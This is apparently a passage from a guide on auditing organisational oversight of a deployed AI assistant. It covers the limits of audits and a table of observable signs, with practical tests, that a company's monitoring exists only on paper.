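No audit can show that a behaviour never happens, since even 2,000 conversations without it are compatible with a rate of 1 in 670. Auditors also need a second source to detect whether the bank left conversations out of the logs. Austin's bus cameras were valuable because Waymo did not control them. An audit can establish that Haddad heard the evidence and gave reasons, but it can't settle whether the refund tip is a good thing, and the head of finance may still think she was wrong.

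### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

An organisation can have a named monitor, a log and a committee and still not control its system. An auditor, a regulator or a new manager can test directly whether it does.

| Sign | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The monitor cannot really pause anything | Ask her to send one topic to human staff while you watch. She has to ask for permission or a password. |
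| The deputy is only a name | Telephone him on her day off. He doesn't know that he is in charge. |
| Reports from users go nowhere | Submit one. A month later it is not in the log. |
| Staff ignore the alarms | They close most alarms within seconds, or someone has raised the threshold without giving a reason. |
| Human reviewers approve everything | Slip in ten cases with known errors. The reviewers pass most of them. |
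| The organisation chooses its targets to fit the results | The file's history shows that someone entered the target after the first measurement. |
| Decisions always favour whoever gains | No record shows a profitable behaviour that the organisation limited or removed. |
| Reviews don't happen | Review dates have passed and nobody has added an entry. |
| Temporary limits have become permanent | Nobody can name the person working on the lasting remedy. |
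| Outsiders always know first | The earliest press report or complaint about each problem is older than the first entry in the log. |

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. A new system may not yet have produced a profitable behaviour that should have been removed, and one late review may only mean somebody was ill. Failed practical tests are harder to explain away. If the monitor can't pause the assistant on a quiet day with an auditor beside her, she won't manage it in an emergency. The organisation should agree on the limits of these tests beforehand and use dummy accounts, so that a planted error never reaches a real customer.
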